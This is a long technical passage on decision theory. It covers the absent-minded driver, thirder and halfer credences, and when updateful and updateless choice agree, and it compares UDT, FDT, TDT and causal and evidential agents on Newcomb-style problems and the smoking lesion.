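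If the driver has no random device, then whatever he plans, he will expect to do better by departing from the plan once when he reaches an exit. If he plans to drive on, he thinks the two exits equally likely, so exiting here is worth 2 on average, against 1 for driving on. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, and driving on just this once would get him home. Aumann and colleagues thought this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, and that nothing guarantees that those options include a random device.

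With other payoffs, too many plans pass. Let the first exit be worth 2, the second 0 and the motel 3. The ex ante value is then 2(1 − p) + 3p², and three plans are stable:

| Plan | Ex ante value | Why he doesn't depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 2 | he must be at the first exit, and driving on once would lead him to exit at the second for 0 |
| Drive on with probability 1/3 | 5/3 | both actions are worth 3/2 |
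| Always drive on | 3 | driving on is worth 3 and exiting averages 1 |

The second of these is the worst plan available to him. Aumann and colleagues accepted that a driver could be stuck with a poor plan, but answered that he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, before his absent-mindedness prevents it.

Schwarz also mistakenly claimed that no plan passes if the first exit has a motel of its own, worth 1. In that case, exiting is worth (1 + 4q)/(1 + q) and driving on is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). These are equal at q = 1/2, which is also the best plan from the bar.

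### Is it wizardry to choose for the other exit?

Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies to their paper by whether the driver made a plan before setting out and whether he can, at one exit, control what he does at later exits.

| Author | What the driver can change at an exit | Chance of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | the present action only | 2/3 |
| Itzhak Gilboa | the present action only, as one of two separate agents with no shared plan | 2/3 |
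| Joseph Halpern | the whole plan, but only at the first exit | 2/3 |
| Pierpaolo Battigalli | the present action, and actions at places his plan would never have taken him | 2/3 |
| Barton Lipman, describing one possible approach | the present action and every later one | 4/9 |

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa treated the problem as a game between two agents who are equally likely to act first. He argued that one should always model decisions so that nobody meets the same observation twice on one path. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other drives on. Half the time the agent who drives on acts first and the other then exits for 4, and otherwise the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is therefore 2, which no plan available to the original driver can achieve.

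Aumann and colleagues called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied by asking what mysterious psychic process would lead a driver to treat his present choice as a one-off that gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Followers of TDT, UDT and FDT would ask the same question, since the driver runs the same procedure on the same input at both exits and so must choose the same p.

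The driver in the replanning calculation accepts only half of this. He assumes his choice settles what he will do later, but treats what he has already done as fixed. A causal agent who could bind his future self would reason the same way. A driver who thinks of himself as settling his procedure's output assumes his choice also settles what he does at the first exit, even when he may already have passed it.

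### Which theories does the driver separate?

The driver has only one observation, "I am at an exit", so choosing a response to it is the same as choosing a whole policy. Agents following UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1 or FDT's main formula therefore maximize 4p − 3p² and continue with probability 2/3. In Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky says it would be strange if the reasonable answer at the exit differed from the best policy or needed a different calculation.

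Dai made a similar point on LessWrong in September 2009, five months before he introduced UDT 1.1. He asked why Aumann, Hart and Perry had developed a more complicated test when the driver could recompute the bar plan at each exit and carry it out. He listed the test's drawbacks, including that it can approve several plans when only one is best, and can approve none if the driver can't randomise. His guesses at the economists' reasons included that the simple answer ignores the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter, and that it may seem too alien for people to follow.

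The calculations do not support describing this dispute as one between act-based and policy-based choice, even though one side defends a plan and the other reconsiders it on the road.

| Way of choosing at the exit | Credence in the first exit | What the choice settles | p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1, FDT | not used | both exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Replanning, credence held fixed | 3/5 | this exit and any later one | 1/3 | 1.00 |
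| Replanning, credence fitted to the new plan | 9/13 | this exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | 3/5 | this exit only | 2/3 | 1.33 |

A driver who replans at an intersection is choosing a policy for the rest of the trip, and he does worse than a driver who chooses only his act at that intersection. UDT 1.0 chooses acts and UDT 1.1 chooses policies, yet they agree on this problem. The driver abandons the plan he made at the bar when he weights his possible locations by how often he visits them and also assumes that his choice settles what he does at more than one of them. If he drops either of these, he keeps the plan.

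What the driver's procedure returns also matters. Dai wrote the problem as a program in which the procedure receives a random string at each exit and must answer "exit" or "drive on". He said that a UDT agent would answer "exit" on a third of the possible strings. The string is part of the observation, and the two instances of the procedure usually receive different strings, so "exit on a third of them" is a policy covering all the strings.

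Suppose there are three equally likely strings and the agent receives the first. If he would drive on given either of the other two, he should exit, because a plan that exits on one string is worth 4/3 and a plan that never exits is worth 1. If he would exit on one of the others, he should drive on. He therefore needs to know what he would do with the other strings, but those choices depend on this one. Dai's two copies face the same problem. A UDT 1.1 agent scores all eight policies, finds three tied at 4/3 and breaks the tie. UDT 1.0 agrees with UDT 1.1 here only if the procedure returns a probability and a device at the exit randomises. Dai acknowledged the following February that in some examples he had described the agent as choosing a function when his formal rule chose only one output. His account of the driver seems to be one of those examples.

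TDT is harder to classify. A TDT agent conditions on his observation, but every possible trip includes at least one exit, so observing "I am at an exit" rules out no trip. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, seeing tails rules out the heads case. The driver's sum over outcomes therefore remains 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3. He runs into difficulty only if he adds a self-locating credence, which is not part of TDT's published formula. Yudkowsky's article leaves unsettled how TDT itself handles the problem, because it credits the answer to an "updateless form" of TDT.

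### Is the trip worth more once it has begun?

The driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit, even if he never changes his plan. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that in the bar he would accept 4/3 as a fair price for selling the trip, but he would refuse that price at the first exit, which he already knew he would reach.

The increase comes from counting some trips twice. In 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver ends up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and in the motel 400 times. The total value is 800 + 400 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. If he averages over the 1,500 exits he sees, he counts each trip that reaches the second exit twice. Only those trips are worth anything, so the total doubles to 2,400, or 8/5 per exit.

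Aumann, Hart and Perry examined the same effect in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*. A passenger travels the same road, and at each exit the car drives on with probability 1/2. At every exit he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car ends up past both exits. Before the trip, the chance of winning is 1/4, so a ticket is worth $25 and he wouldn't buy one. At an exit, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first, where the chance of winning is 1/4, and 1/3 to being at the second, where it is 1/2. His overall chance of winning is now 1/3, so the ticket is worth $33.33 and he buys it.

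| Where the car leaves the road | Probability | Passenger's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | −$30 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | −$60 |
| Passes both | 1/4 | $200 − $60 = $140 |

He makes $5 per trip on average. His change of mind is sound because he buys a ticket each time he reaches an exit, and the tickets at the second exit are good value. A credence weighted by visits is the right one to use for a bet he can make at every visit. It misleads the replanning driver because he treats his choice as also settling what he does at other visits. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reached a similar conclusion in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. He accepts that the driver evaluates his plan differently on the road but argues that the driver has no serious reason to abandon it.

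### Matching the credence to the decision rule

Philosophers usually discuss the choice between weighting by visits and its rival with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" say she should keep it at 1/2, since she always knew that she would wake up.

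A thirder at an exit gives the first exit a credence of 1/(1 + p). A halfer gives each complete trip the probability it had in the bar, then divides that probability equally among the exits the trip reaches. Trips that end at the first exit have probability 1 − p and the rest have probability p, so the halfer's credence in the first exit is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. With p = 2/3, the halfer's credence is 2/3 and the thirder's is 3/5.

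Schwarz worked out what an evidential driver would do as a thirder and as a halfer. Such a driver treats his choice of p as evidence about both exits, including how likely he is to have reached the second. If he is a thirder, his expected value is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest at p ≈ 0.53, which has an ex ante value of about 1.28. The numerator is twice the ex ante value because every trip with a nonzero payoff reaches both exits, and he counts it at each. If he is a halfer, each outcome keeps the probability it had in the bar, so his expected value equals the ex ante value, 4p − 3p². Schwarz concluded that the paradox is a problem only for thirders. In a later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, he found that the four combinations of halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory each lead to a different solution.

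Halfing has its own problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein had noticed. Suppose an agent makes one stop if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and all the stops look alike. At each stop someone offers her a bet that gains $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer gives heads a probability of 1/2, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But if the coin landed tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents per play on average.

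This betting argument works against a halfer who treats each bet as a separate act. But an evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts at the other stop, so she compares a half chance of winning $1.10 with a half chance of losing $2 and refuses. Thirding and treating one's choices as linked each correct for counting acts separately, so an agent who does both corrects twice.

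Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has an example of this double correction. An agent chooses Left or Right once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first choice. Left pays $5 after heads, and Right pays $2 each time after tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left has an expected value of $2.50 and always choosing Right $2. The table adds a second version in which Left pays only $3, so Right becomes the better policy.

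| | Left pays $5: value of Left, Right | Left pays $3: value of Left, Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | $2.50, $2.00 | $1.50, $2.00 |
| Thirder, causal | $1.67, $1.33 | $1.00, $1.33 |
| Halfer, evidential | $2.50, $2.00 | $1.50, $2.00 |
| Thirder, evidential | $1.67, **$2.67** | $1.00, $2.67 |
| Halfer, causal | $2.50, $1.00 | **$1.50**, $1.00 |

The bold figures mark the wrong choices. The evidential thirder chooses Right in the first version because she counts the two tails awakenings in both her credence and her decision rule. The causal halfer chooses Left in the second version because she counts them in neither.

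Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the two successful pairings in 2022. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, call them generalised thirding with causal decision theory, and generalised double halving with evidential decision theory. An agent following the ex ante best policy finds no improvement at any observation, whichever pairing she uses. So an updateful agent can have credences about where she is and still approve the updateless plan, provided that her credences and decision rule form one of these pairings.

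If the agent has only one observation, the evidential halfer's test is stricter than the causal thirder's, because it accepts only the ex ante best policy. With the payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, the evidential halfer drives on for certain and gets 3, while the causal thirder could also accept always exiting. If the agent has several observations, neither test guarantees the best policy, because reaching it may require changing two responses at once, as with the red and green buttons. Conitzer adds that an evidential agent's choice after one observation may be evidence about her choices after similar ones, in which case the proof that halfing works no longer holds.

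The 2016 forum post "In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy" covers the causal half of this result. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which leads to thirding. The converse is false, since a causal thirder would accept some policies that a UDT agent would not choose.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends this approach to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation. Suppose she gives this a probability of 1/2 and cares only about the money the real agent gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, and if she is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. Purely causal reasoning therefore favours one-boxing, which is better in expectation by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The paper also develops generalised generalised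 thirding, a way of forming such beliefs without assuming that any simulation exists.

### Later work on imperfect recall

Game theorists have mostly kept the approach of Aumann, Hart and Perry. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended it to games with several forgetful players and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a player who can't tell how many rounds have passed decides whether to accept an offer while holding fixed what he would do in later rounds. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, prefer an ex ante notion, in which players choose strategies before the game and are committed to them.

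Aumann and colleagues took the agreement between the bar plan and the choice at the exit to be general. Board found an exception in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*. Normally, if the driver can't tell which exit he is at when he reaches the second, he can't tell at the first either. Piccione and Rubinstein had mentioned a driver who recognises the first exit when he reaches it, but doesn't know which exit he is at when he reaches the second. Board found that when the driver's uncertainty is one-sided like this, the best plan from the bar can fail the test at the exit.

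Other researchers study how hard it is to find the best policy. Any single-player problem with imperfect recall amounts to maximising a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities of each action at each observation. For the driver this polynomial is 4p − 3p², and with ten identical exits it would have degree ten. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the ex ante best policy is the point where the polynomial is highest. They also showed that a policy passes the evidential halfer's test exactly when the player cannot improve it by changing her response to a single observation. It passes the causal thirder's test exactly when it satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a maximum.

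The strategy with the highest expected payoff can be very hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even to tell whether some strategy reaches a target value or every strategy falls short of it by a fixed margin. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems. The paper's algorithms therefore search for causal equilibria, which are easier to find. Every game with imperfect recall has one, according to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024).

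Much of this difficulty has little to do with absentmindedness. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the causal and evidential equilibria differ only when a player can meet the same observation twice on one path. If she cannot, changing her present act has the same effect as changing her response to the observation. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) proves that in games where no observation can repeat on a path, any loss of information can be recast as the player forgetting her own past actions. Finding the best plan in these games is still hard in general, because she may need to coordinate her responses to different observations. The driver never has to do this because he has only one observation.

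## When do updating and not updating lead to the same choice?

In ordinary life, an agent who updates on what she sees and an agent who does not almost always act alike. They part ways when a predictor, a copy or a faulty memory upsets one of three conditions:

- (a) The chance of each observation does not depend on the agent's policy.
- (b) The payoff that follows an observation depends on her policy only through the action she takes there.
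- (c) No observation occurs twice in one run of the problem.

When all three hold, the best policy is the updateful choice made at every observation.

### The proof

Suppose first that the agent makes one observation in each run. If her policy is π, then P(x | π) is the chance that she observes x, v(x, π) is her average payoff in the runs where she does, and V(π) is the policy's ex ante value.

```
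V(π)  =  Σ over x of  P(x | π) · v(x, π)
      =  Σ over x of  P(x) · v(x, π)          by (a)
      =  Σ over x of  P(x) · v(x, π(x))       by (b)
```

The last line has one term for each observation, and each entry in the policy appears in only one term. The total is therefore highest when each term is highest. P(x) is the same whatever she does on x, so her best action there is the one with the highest v(x, a).

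An updateful agent who sees x chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given x. By (c), she acts on x only once in a run, so deciding what to do now is the same as deciding what to do on seeing x. She therefore also maximises v(x, a).

The proof also covers runs with several observations if the total payoff is the sum of a separate payoff for each observation, as in a series of unrelated bets. When two actions tie, the agents may choose differently, but neither does worse as a result.

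Both agents must also agree on what depends on a choice. Newcomb's problem has only one observation and meets all three conditions, so TDT and UDT agents both take one box. A causal agent takes both boxes because she calculates v(x, a) differently, not because she updates.

### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose it rains on 30 mornings in 100. A forecaster announces rain on 24 of those 30 mornings and, wrongly, on 7 of the 70 dry ones. For a commuter, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs 2 points, and getting wet without one costs 10. Her costs over 100 mornings are:

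| | 31 mornings when she hears "rain" | 69 mornings when she hears "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 62 | 138 |
| Leave it at home | 240 | 60 |

If she is updateless, she scores each of the four policies by adding one figure from each column. It costs 200 to always carry, 300 to never carry, 122 to follow the forecast, and 378 to do the opposite, so she follows the forecast.

If she updates on hearing "rain", she gives rain a probability of 24/31. Carrying the umbrella has a loss of 2 and leaving it has an average loss of 7.74, so she carries it. If she hears "dry", carrying it still has a loss of 2, but leaving it has an average loss of 0.87, so she leaves it. Updating divides both figures in a column by the same number of mornings, so the smaller figure stays smaller.

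### Dai's urn

Dai used a similar case in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to show that his theory can reproduce Bayesian reasoning without explicit updating. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for that draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. Its goal is to maximise its average total score over all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls.

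The AI's observation is the list of colours drawn so far. Its predictions have no effect on the draws, so (a) holds. Each score depends only on the prediction made for that draw, so (b) holds. The list grows with every draw, so it never repeats and (c) holds.

Take the AI's prediction p for the list "red". Half of the orders start with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red as well. The prediction therefore adds this much to the average total:

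```
1/2 × [ 4/9 × log p  +  5/9 × log(1 − p) ]
```

The slope is zero when (4/9)/p = (5/9)/(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9. The orders that start with white keep their full weight, but they contribute the same amount whatever p is. A Bayesian who had seen the red ball would discard those orders and double the weight of the others, which changes the factor of 1/2 to 1 but leaves the best p at 4/9. After any list, the best prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red.

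Dai printed a sample run in which these predictions scored about −7.98 in total. Every other order gives the same total, because the predictions give each of the 252 possible sequences of five reds and five whites a probability of 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. An AI that said 1/2 every time would score −10.

Dai added that the AI could approximate these predictions by brute force, generating random functions from lists to predictions and keeping one with a high average score. This method searches over whole policies, whereas his formal rule of 2009 picked one output at a time. Both methods lead to the same predictions here, which may help explain why the example did not lead him to the fault he found six months later.

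### Which condition each problem breaks

| Problem | Condition that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | (a) | She is 99% likely to see the million if she would leave the $1,000, and 1% likely if she would take it |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | (a) | His chance of reaching the city depends on whether he would pay there |
| Counterfactual mugging | (b) | Her payoff on heads depends on her response to tails |
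| Dai's two copies | (b) | Copy 1's payoff depends on what the policy tells copy 2 to do |
| Absent-minded driver | (c) | He may see the same exit sign twice in one trip |

Condition (b) resembles a distinction in Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*. There, an updateful TDT agent can be fairly judged only on problems where her payoff depends solely on what she does given the observations she actually made. An updateless agent can also be fairly judged on problems where her payoff depends on what she would do given any observation. By this standard, counterfactual mugging is a fair test of UDT but not of TDT. The driver has only one possible observation, so his problem is fair to both.

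### The conditions are not necessary

Updating and not updating can lead to the same choice even when a condition fails. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem is right only 50.01% of the time. The chance of a full box depends slightly on the agent's policy, so condition (a) fails. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when box B is full is worth $500,599.90 on average, and a policy of taking both boxes is worth $500,900, so the updateless agent takes both boxes, as the updateful agent does.

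Condition (b) fails in Slepnev's obedience game, but obeying an instruction is still best whatever the rest of the policy is. Condition (c) fails for the forgetful passenger, who may see two identical exits and can buy a ticket at each. His purchases don't affect where the car goes and his winnings add up across tickets, so the plan he would make before the trip is also the one he prefers at an exit, if he weights his credences by visits.

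Condition (a) also fails whenever early actions affect later observations. Suppose the commuter loses half a point each morning she gets the forecast. She hears "rain" only if she gets it, so her policy affects the chance of that observation. Getting and following the forecast loses her 122 + 50 = 172 points over 100 mornings, compared with 200 for always carrying the umbrella, so she plans to get it. When she then hears "rain", she updates and carries the umbrella, as she had planned.

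### Plans made in advance in game theory

Game theorists have a weaker condition, perfect recall, that covers the commuter who buys her forecast. A player has perfect recall if, whenever she acts, she remembers everything she has observed and done. If such a player cannot tell which of several situations she is in, she made the same earlier choices on the way to all of them. Her policy therefore multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, which cancels when she updates. So the plan that was best at the start remains best at every point she reaches by following it.

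The transparent Newcomb problem is different because the agent's chance of seeing the million depends on what she would do *after* seeing it, whereas the commuter's chance of hearing "rain" depends on something she has already done and remembers.

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent when her later preferences agree with her advance plans. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If so, that justification does not apply in problems where updating leads an agent away from her best plan, and a theorist who favors updating in those problems needs another reason.

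As Battigalli (1997) noted, game theorists regarded perfect recall as part of rationality, so updating and not updating seldom led to different choices in their models. The choices do differ for some forgetful players, such as the absent-minded driver. Perfect recall is sufficient for the two to agree, but not necessary. *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) concerns how little a player can remember while the two still agree. Kline's *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* gives conditions weaker than perfect recall under which the usual relationships between equilibria still hold.

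Half of the result holds however much the player forgets, because no single changed response can improve on the best advance plan. But a plan may not be the best even if no single change improves it. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player gets 1 for playing R and then Y, 5 for playing L, R and X in that order, and 0 otherwise. If she starts with L, she cannot tell her first move from her second. Always playing R and then Y is worth 1, and she gains nothing by changing either response alone. Choosing L or R with equal probability each time and then playing X is worth 5/4. When (a), (b) and (c) hold, a plan that no single change improves is always the best, because no term in the sum involves two responses.

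### Predictors in a game tree

A game tree cannot directly represent a predictor, because the probabilities of its chance moves do not depend on the player's strategy. A modeller can still include a predictor by having it simulate the agent. If neither the agent nor the simulation can tell which of the two she is, the same observation occurs twice in one run, so (c) fails.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives a model of this kind for a predictor who is right 75% of the time in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills box B with probability 1/2, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking both is worth $251,000. Because the agent acts once after heads and twice after tails, a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being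 the simulation. If she is also a causal agent who wants money only for the real player, she expects to gain $1,000,000/3 − $2,000/3, or about $332,667, more by taking one box than by taking both.

Her updateful choice then matches the updateless one. But the method can fail if the forecast jumps abruptly as the agent's probability of taking one box changes. In some such cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating credence leads a causal agent to accept the best policy.

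### Taking one's own policy as evidence

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied agents who alternately act and observe in a world whose hidden state may influence both. All their agents update on what has happened so far. An action-evidential agent then treats her next action as evidence, a policy-evidential agent treats her whole remaining policy as evidence, and a causal agent treats neither as evidence.

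A policy-evidential agent may appear able to break (a) at will. Suppose she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, with a 1% chance that she would sing if it rained and a 99% chance that she would walk quietly if it stayed dry. Given that she follows the policy "sing if it rains, walk quietly if it is dry", the probability of rain is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.495) = 1%. So if she dislikes rain, she has an absurd reason to plan to sing in it.

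Everitt and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every action in a policy be the best one at the time of acting. Once it is raining, singing has no advantage, so most policies of this sort don't meet the requirement.

But the requirement set by Everitt and colleagues also excludes the policy of leaving $1,000 behind after seeing the million. In one of their examples, the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents decline to look, even for free, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing inside. Everitt and colleagues hold that the winning response is to be indifferent to looking and take one box. Under conditions (a) to (c), no agent has a reason to refuse free information, since she could plan to ignore it.

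### Binding oneself in advance

An updateful agent who foresees that updating will cost her money has a reason to commit herself beforehand. If she can choose any binding policy before she observes anything, and her choice can still affect the forecast, she ranks policies by their ex ante value and adopts the updateless one. How early she must act depends on how she thinks about her choices. In the transparent Newcomb problem, someone might offer to bind her to leave the $1,000 if box B is full:

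| Time of the offer | Causal agent | Evidential agent, or updateful functional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | accepts | accepts |
| After the forecast, before she sees the boxes | declines | accepts |
| After she sees the million | declines | declines |

In the middle row, the causal agent thinks box B is only 1% likely to be full, because she expects the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both boxes. Binding herself cannot change what is in the box and would cost her $1,000 if it is full, an average loss of $10. The other agents treat the prediction as linked to what they do now. If the predictor could foresee the offer and their response, they expect $990,010 from binding themselves and $11,000 from refusing. Once they have seen the million, a commitment gains them nothing.

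Everitt and colleagues give an example of such a commitment in the ordinary Newcomb problem. For $300,000, an agent can sign a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if she is offered the contract before the forecast. Taking both boxes would then leave her $1,000 worse off than taking one, so she will take one, and a 99% accurate predictor will usually fill box B. She expects $690,000 after the fee, compared with $11,000 without the contract. She would not sign after the forecast, because the contract could no longer affect what is in box B. The evidential agents never sign, because they already intend to take one box.

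*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes in a footnote that if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent could never commit to a policy in time to influence the forecast, which would already be in the past at every moment of her life.

The forum post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes updateless choice as a kind of retroactive commitment. An agent could not have thought through every useful commitment when she came into existence, so she later acts as if she had made such commitments at about that time.

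Governments can also gain by binding themselves in advance. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, but would put up a dam to protect any houses that appeared there. Builders foresee the dam and build. The chance that the government will find houses there depends on how it would respond to them, so (a) fails. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott formalised this kind of inconsistency in 1977. According to *Time consistent institutional design*, economists who study the best policy usually choose the plan that looks best at the start, even though it will not look best later. They call this Ramsey policy.

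### Choosing a policy after updating

An agent could also update on her observation and then compare whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues found it hard to think of a reasonable problem where this would differ from updating and comparing actions, and the proof above explains why. If (b) holds at x, then v(x, π) equals v(x, π(x)), so once she has conditioned on x, the rest of her policy makes no difference. This applies to the transparent Newcomb problem, where her payoff given a full box depends only on what she does when the box is full. It also applies to counterfactual mugging at the point when Omega asks for the $100.

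But Dai's two copies are a counterexample. Copy 1 knows her number, but copy 2 still exists, and copy 2's choice affects the payoff. If both compare policies, they still get the money because they break ties the same way, whereas copies who compare only actions must guess each other's choice. So an agent who updates but chooses between policies solves the problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1, although she still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

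Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample for evidential agents. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent can pay a doctor to test for and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that he would not pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that he is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has observed the same things, but he has not yet met a kitten, so he has no such evidence and goes to the doctor.

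Even in the ordinary Newcomb problem, a causal agent's choice depends on whether she chooses an act or a rule. In the grid of MacDermott and colleagues, she takes both boxes if she chooses her act and one box if she chooses her rule. She has no informative observation in this problem, so the difference comes entirely from choosing the rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent does the same thing whether she intervenes on her next action or on her whole future policy, which seems to contradict this result. But they treat adopting a policy as fixing a series of future acts, none of which can affect a forecast already made, whereas MacDermott and colleagues treat a policy as the disposition that the predictor examines.

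MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with a single decision variable, so their paper doesn't cover the sequence of doctor and kitten. Their remark is most likely to hold for evidential and functional agents when they decide once and no copy acting on a different observation affects their payoff.

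## How do UDT and FDT differ over what depends on a choice?

A UDT 1.1 agent and an agent using the policy-based version of FDT score the same policies with the same prior probabilities, but they can still disagree about what a policy would lead to. An FDT agent works this out by intervening on her procedure's output in a graph, whereas Dai wants his agent to condition on a mathematical statement about that output, such as "this program outputs Y".

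### Intervening and conditioning

In Newcomb's problem, the two methods give the same answer. If the FDT agent sets the output of her procedure S to "one box" in her graph, the forecast changes too, so box B is 99% likely to be full.

Dai's agent has no such graph. She is unsure what S returns, just as she might be unsure of 123 × 456 before multiplying. Suppose she initially thinks "one box" and "two boxes" are equally likely. She then assigns a probability of 49.5% to "S returns one box and box B is full" and 0.5% to "S returns one box and box B is empty". Conditional on "S returns one box", the probability that box B is full is therefore 49.5/50 = 99%. Both agents value one-boxing at $990,000.

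The methods agree because everything correlated with S's output (her act, the forecast and the contents of the box) lies downstream of it. They can disagree when the output is also correlated with something that isn't downstream, because conditioning on the output keeps that correlation while intervening on it doesn't.

Dai's agent conditions on "source code X outputs policy Y" rather than "I take one box" because the second statement would require the theory to explain what "I" refers to, and Dai expects trouble from treating that as a basic fact about the world. But X has only one output, so the first statement is true for only one Y, and an agent who knew all of mathematics would give it probability 0 for every other Y. Dai's agent therefore needs probabilities that reflect uncertainty about mathematics.

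In an early argument on LessWrong, Yudkowsky warned Dai that conditioning might mislead such an agent. In essence, his example, which came from Drescher, has an agent choose any whole number from 1 to 7 and receive that many dollars. She knows that she always picks the most valuable option, so if she picked 6, it would have to be worth at least as much as 7. She might then conclude that choosing 6 would pay her $7 or more.

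Someone who learned that a perfect maximiser had picked 6 could reasonably draw that conclusion, but it doesn't help in deciding what to pick. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald had not shot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else had. But on the standard account, if Oswald had not fired, nobody else would have. We can use an intervention to work out what would have happened, because it cuts the link between the agent's choice and her reasons for it.

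Dai replied that his agent wouldn't make this mistake. To evaluate 6, she runs the world program with 6 in place of her own output and gets $6. While predicting the consequences, she may assume that 6 looked best to her, which could help her predict that a similar agent will also pick 6, but she drops that assumption before calculating the payoff. His reply depends on how the agent's mathematical intuition works.

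### Why FDT was not called UDT

Soares has given this disagreement as one reason for not calling the new theory UDT. In a message in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he says that Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on reasoning with causal-style graphs. As Soares recalls, Dai is holding out for an account based on conditioning under uncertainty about mathematics. Soares says he does not want to put words in Dai's mouth, but he remembers this as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

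Soares also says he tried to make the paper's formalisation general enough to allow for Dai's approach. A footnote describes an "evidential version of FDT", in which the agent conditions on FDT's output instead of intervening on it. Yudkowsky and Soares did not adopt this version because they had no formal definition of conditional probability that works when the logical sentence being conditioned on is false. The dispute is therefore between Dai's account and the paper's main equation.

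The LessWrong thread *How is it different from Updateless decision theory?* includes the same message from Soares and a request for the simplest problem on which UDT and FDT disagree. The smoking lesion is the obvious candidate, because evidential and causal agents disagree about it.

### The smoking lesion

In the FDT paper's version, the lesion makes the agent value smoking at $1,000 instead of −$1, and she cannot tell which preference she has. She values avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000. Her chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it.

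The agent has two possible sets of preferences and so two possible procedures, and the lesion determines which one controls her act. Suppose she has the lesion but does not know it. She then intervenes on the output of the procedure that has a smoker's preferences. Let p be her probability of having the lesion and q her probability that the other procedure would also output smoking.

```
Smoke:    p × ($10,000 + $1,000)  +  (1 − p) × ($990,000 + $1,000q)
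Refrain:  p × $10,000             +  (1 − p) × ($990,000 + $1,000q)
```

Smoking is better by $1,000p, so she smokes. The intervention leaves p unchanged because her graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to the lesion.

A plain updateless evidential agent conditions on her own rule, which she treats as an ordinary fact about herself. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, she infers from the rule "smoke" that she has the lesion. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining is worth $990,000, so she refrains. MacDermott and colleagues class UDT with FDT, and their classification implies that a UDT agent should smoke.

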